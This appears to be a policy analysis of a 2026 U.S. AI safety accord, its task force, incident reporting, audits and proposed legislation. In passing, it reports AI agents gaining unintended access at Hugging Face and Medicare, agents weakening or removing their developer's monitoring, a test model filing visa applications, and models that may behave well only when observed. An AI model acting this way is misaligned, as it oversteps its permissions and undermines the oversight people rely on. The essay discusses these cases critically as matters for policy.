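The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence", asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these layers in detail.

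In the first layer, the company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. This monitoring has to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

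Large companies already check their financial accounts in much this way. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting standards, and the accord sets no equivalent standards for AI. An AI auditor would have to assess whether a company's own controls are working, so a company with modest controls could pass easily. Under the accord, the auditor would also report its findings to the board, not to the government.

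The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the text after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text.

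Almost the reverse happened in Europe, where Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code of Practice and Meta refused. The Code is far more demanding than the American text and requires signatories to give the AI Office their test results. Meta's willingness to write the American text suggests that it objected to the Code's contents or legal effect, rather than to safety commitments in general.

### How binding is it?

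Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It has no penalties and originally had no timetable. According to its text, turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the signatories disagree with some officials about how much this matters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

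Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex, and he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Complexity is a fair objection to a quick inspection by generalists but a weaker one to outside scrutiny in general, since METR and UK AISI already test frontier models and the accord itself requires an outside evaluator.

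Trump's list left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which might be the agency best placed to give the accord some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never arranged. If the developer were publicly listed, its investors could bring a similar claim. But these laws punish false statements, so a developer that openly withdrew from the accord, or hired an undemanding auditor and described the work accurately, would probably be safe.

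Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, thinks self-policing cannot work while developers race one another and the public suffers the consequences of their mistakes. According to Duball, he wants strong legal liability and regulation. The accord does little about the race, because a company that spends an extra month on safety has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

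### Which dangers it covers

As written, the accord covers more than Executive Order 14409. It names biological and chemical risks, so a model's biology skills can be examined even if the model isn't good at hacking. Its reference to unintended access describes what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face and Medicare. "Alignment" could cover the October cases, in which agents weakened OpenAI's own monitoring without breaking into anything.

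The accord could also apply earlier than the order, because its monitoring begins during training, while the order's access period counts back from a planned release. If "deployment" includes use inside the company, a model built only for research would be subject to the controls throughout its life. California's SB 53 uses the word to mean only making a model available to a third party, and a company could argue that the accord should be read the same way.

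The accord's listed risks do not include AI research acceleration. A company might count its models' ability to do research among the "capabilities" it monitors, as Anthropic does under its own policy. But another signatory could leave research speed out and still say it was following the text.

The accord's commitments apply only to the six companies. They do not cover Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers, or nonprofits such as the Arc Institute, which released the biology model Evo 2.

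### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

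*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. Most of these people work on security, finance or technology. The list does not include the health department or the Energy Department, whose laboratories have the most expertise in weapons of mass destruction.

Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It cannot order a test or fine a developer, although some of its members run agencies with their own powers.

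The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. By the end of that period, it has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

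One option is a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which Clayton may allow AI companies to set up, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this model from finance because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body, FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them.

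FINRA's power depends on public law, however. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. An AI body without statutory backing could expel a developer, but the developer could keep training and selling models. Microsoft and Amazon could decline to join, as they declined to sign the accord.

### A report on three kinds of risk

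At the October meeting, the task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report has three subjects: cybersecurity, including the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity, including dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability".

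For cybersecurity, the government already has a classified benchmark and a designation procedure, so the advisers can focus on whether they work. Biosecurity is harder because officials would first have to choose a measure. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis.

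A trigger of this kind would link a result to a response in advance. For instance, a rule might require every developer with a comparable model to tighten its filters within a week if a laboratory trial finds that AI raises beginners' success rate by 15 percentage points. Officials could then debate the threshold while no company has a product at stake, instead of starting the debate after a bad result, when people are already using the model.

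The third subject, "model control and accountability", is the closest the task force has come to naming autonomy. "Control" might mean keeping models inside their test environments, which is largely security engineering, or it might also include whether developers understand what their models tend to do. "Accountability" seems to concern who is responsible when an agent breaks into something that nobody told it to attack. Neither word covers research acceleration well, because a company can double its research speed while keeping its models fully under control.

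### An early-warning system for incidents

The task force's most specific plan is for Michael to build an incident reporting system. According to Stan's account of the October meeting, it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". In a message to AI companies that week, the four leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

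Including jailbreaks could make the system useful for biology. If a beginner gets past a chatbot's filters and obtains real help with growing a virus, the jailbreak would be reportable even if the police stop the attack. Under SB 53, the same event isn't a reportable incident, because nobody has been hurt. But the system would need a severity threshold. If a developer's users try 10,000 jailbreaks a day and 1% of them work, the developer would send 100 reports a day, most of them trivial.

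How well the plans cover autonomy depends largely on how Michael defines "other issues". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Filling in a government form need not involve hacking, so a list limited to breaches and hacks could miss similar incidents, as well as an agent that removes a monitor from its own company's software.

An early-warning system can help only once the developer knows what happened, and OpenAI may have taken weeks to discover the Medicare breach. If the accord's internal controls work, they could shorten such delays.

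The task force can't require anyone to report, so it must rely on companies' cooperation or on pressure from other agencies. The companies know from Anthropic's experience in June that the government can use export controls at short notice. This might make them report sooner, or make them reluctant to submit a report that could get their product withdrawn. Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by protecting people who promptly report some kinds of mistake. Such protection for AI developers would be most useful for near misses, where officials have the most to learn and companies have little legal reason to report.

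### The December deadlines

On 3 December, the six companies met the task force and agreed on dates for their commitments under the accord, which Semafor called "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The table follows the White House statement as reproduced in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

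| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own staff, appoint an outside auditor, and make public a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

These dates improve on a pledge with no timetable, and anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by the new year. They don't include a deadline for the auditor to finish.

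The order of the deadlines also limits what the task force can learn before it reports. An auditor that starts on 31 December may wait a month for minimum standards to audit against. The board committee could meet on 31 January without findings from the auditor, and the task force's 120 days end 12 days later. The task force will therefore have to judge self-regulation mostly by whether companies have set up the teams and committees, because there will be very little evidence about whether these find problems.

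METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, with unusually good access. An auditor who began similar work on 1 January would finish in the second half of March.

### Government hazard levels and resident examiners

Under more ambitious plans, the government would decide which results make a model dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control, and station examiners inside the companies.

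With separate levels, regulators would not have to use a hacking score as a measure of other risks. A model could be at a high level for weapons and a low one for cyber, and its developer would need safeguards against the weapons risk. Having the government set the levels would also prevent a developer from changing its own threshold shortly before a release, as Anthropic did before releasing Mythos 5.

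Each level still has to be defined by a test. For cyber, officials could place a model at the top level if it broke into a hardened cyber range. For weapons, they could set cutoff scores and presume that models scoring above them are dangerous. Loss of control has no comparable test, and a level based on capability alone would treat equally capable models the same even if they behaved differently.

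Resident examiners could help with this, because they don't have to rely on a single score. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they can walk into the control room and read the maintenance records. An examiner at an AI company could read monitoring alerts, watch how staff respond, and see a new model when engineers start using it. If an agent switched off a monitor, the examiner might find out within a week, even if the company never planned to release the model.

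Examiners who spend years at one company can come to see its problems the way its managers do, which is one reason the nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors. Examiners also need technical skills that AI companies pay very well for. If the government hired too few capable people, its examiners would depend on the company to explain what they were looking at.

The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations instead. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim of something like the Medicare breach would have a claim without proving what the company intended.

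Under the act, CAISI could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues think this power, together with a power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on growth. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so widely with the method that a company accused of growing too fast could easily dispute the finding. Computing power is easier to count, but capping it doesn't stop AI agents from finding better training methods, which would let the company get more out of the same chips. The oversight power would have to address those gains.

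Developers are also proposing rules. OpenAI has published papers on the democratic governance of frontier AI, and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in early December for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Such standards would have to cover internal models, since a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

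### Opposition from the White House

None of these bills has much chance of becoming law soon without the president's support. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. The accord fits that position because it lets the administration respond to the summer's incidents without a new rule.

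Congress has not settled on an alternative. According to Duball, Speaker Johnson said in September that technological change had made an earlier House task force's conclusions obsolete, and he called consensus "elusive". Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should improve the chances of hearings and votes, but Trump could still veto a bill.

A defence bill is one way round this problem, because Congress passes one every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. In June, legislators proposed amendments to the bill that defined AI security risk broadly. A broad definition would let officials examine risks beyond hacking, but they would still need a way to measure those risks. Disagreement about measurement is harder to settle than disagreement about the definition's wording.

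### Should Congress wait for better measures?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that agreed measures for loss of control, self-improvement and even CBRN weapons do not yet exist. If Congress displaced state law before such measures existed, there would be a period with no working rules.

The institute is clearly right about loss of control. METR has shown that an outsider can make an informed estimate of self-improvement, but not one precise enough to settle a legal dispute. CBRN is a partial exception, because a regulator can use inexpensive tests to decide which models don't need safeguards, even without knowing exactly how much the others would help an attacker.

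The objection to displacing state law first is the stronger part of the argument. A federal system built on hazard levels would depend on an agreed measure of danger, which none of the duties in California's SB 53 requires. Congress could therefore replace weak rules already in force with stronger ones that officials can't yet apply.

Suppose a federal law cancelled the state rules on the day the president signed it and gave the new regulator 18 months to write its standards. If the loss-of-control standard then took another year, developers would have no duty to address that risk for two and a half years. By METR's estimate, Anthropic at its current pace would make about as much progress on well-specified tasks in that time as it used to make in five years.

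Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state law in force until the federal duties begin. The three main bills now before it don't override stronger state laws, but the original FRONTIER Act did, and a Republican sponsor may ask for this again in return for support.

Supporters of early legislation reply that law creates the demand for measurement, and there is good evidence that it does. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to set up a benchmarking process for cyber, and the new DNA policy requires NIST to develop tests for companies that screen orders. Nobody has a comparable duty to run laboratory trials of new models.

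The companies involved could also easily afford such trials if the law required them. At the 2025 trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 180 people would cost roughly $2.2 million, and two a year would cost roughly $4.5 million. METR sees the shortage of people who can run these trials as the larger obstacle, but steady demand would give more researchers a reason to learn how.

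Demand for a test is less likely to produce a good one for loss of control. Developers already have strong reasons to want one, and they still can't tell whether a model behaves well because it detects that it is being observed. A legal deadline might produce a poor test, and companies would then train their models to pass it. A law could more usefully require measures that would help researchers develop a test later, such as incident reports, monitoring records and access for outside researchers.

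### Is cybersecurity a good place to start?

The plans so far rely heavily on people who work on security. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord, and a Pentagon official is building the reporting system. Fidler and Kristoffersen warn in *Lawfare* that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices.

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how this can happen. A claim about hacking was enough to shut down two products within hours, although the government had not publicly explained why other models that could reproduce the same exploit stayed on sale. Labeling biology restrictions as security measures would hide the choices they involve just as easily. Anthropic's first restrictions on dual-use biology, for example, blocked a lot of ordinary research. A country has to weigh the medical research it would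 slow down against how much harder a rare attack would become, and expertise in defending networks doesn't help with that.

Describing research acceleration as a security risk might similarly justify protecting a model's weights from foreign spies, but that protection would not limit how fast the company could automate its research. Whether to set such a limit is a separate decision.

The case for building on existing agencies is mainly practical. The NSA and CAISI already have technical staff and can handle classified material, whereas a new regulator would have to hire people and write procedures while models kept improving.

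This argument justifies using the agencies' staff and facilities, but it doesn't justify letting a cyber threshold decide which models they examine. CAISI already tests for biological risks under its voluntary agreements, and the weapons laboratories could join it without any change to the NSA's role. Officials who have to defend their decisions in public could then decide how much danger to accept and how much to restrict research to reduce it. That is difficult at present because the benchmark is classified and the August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't see which choices the government has made.
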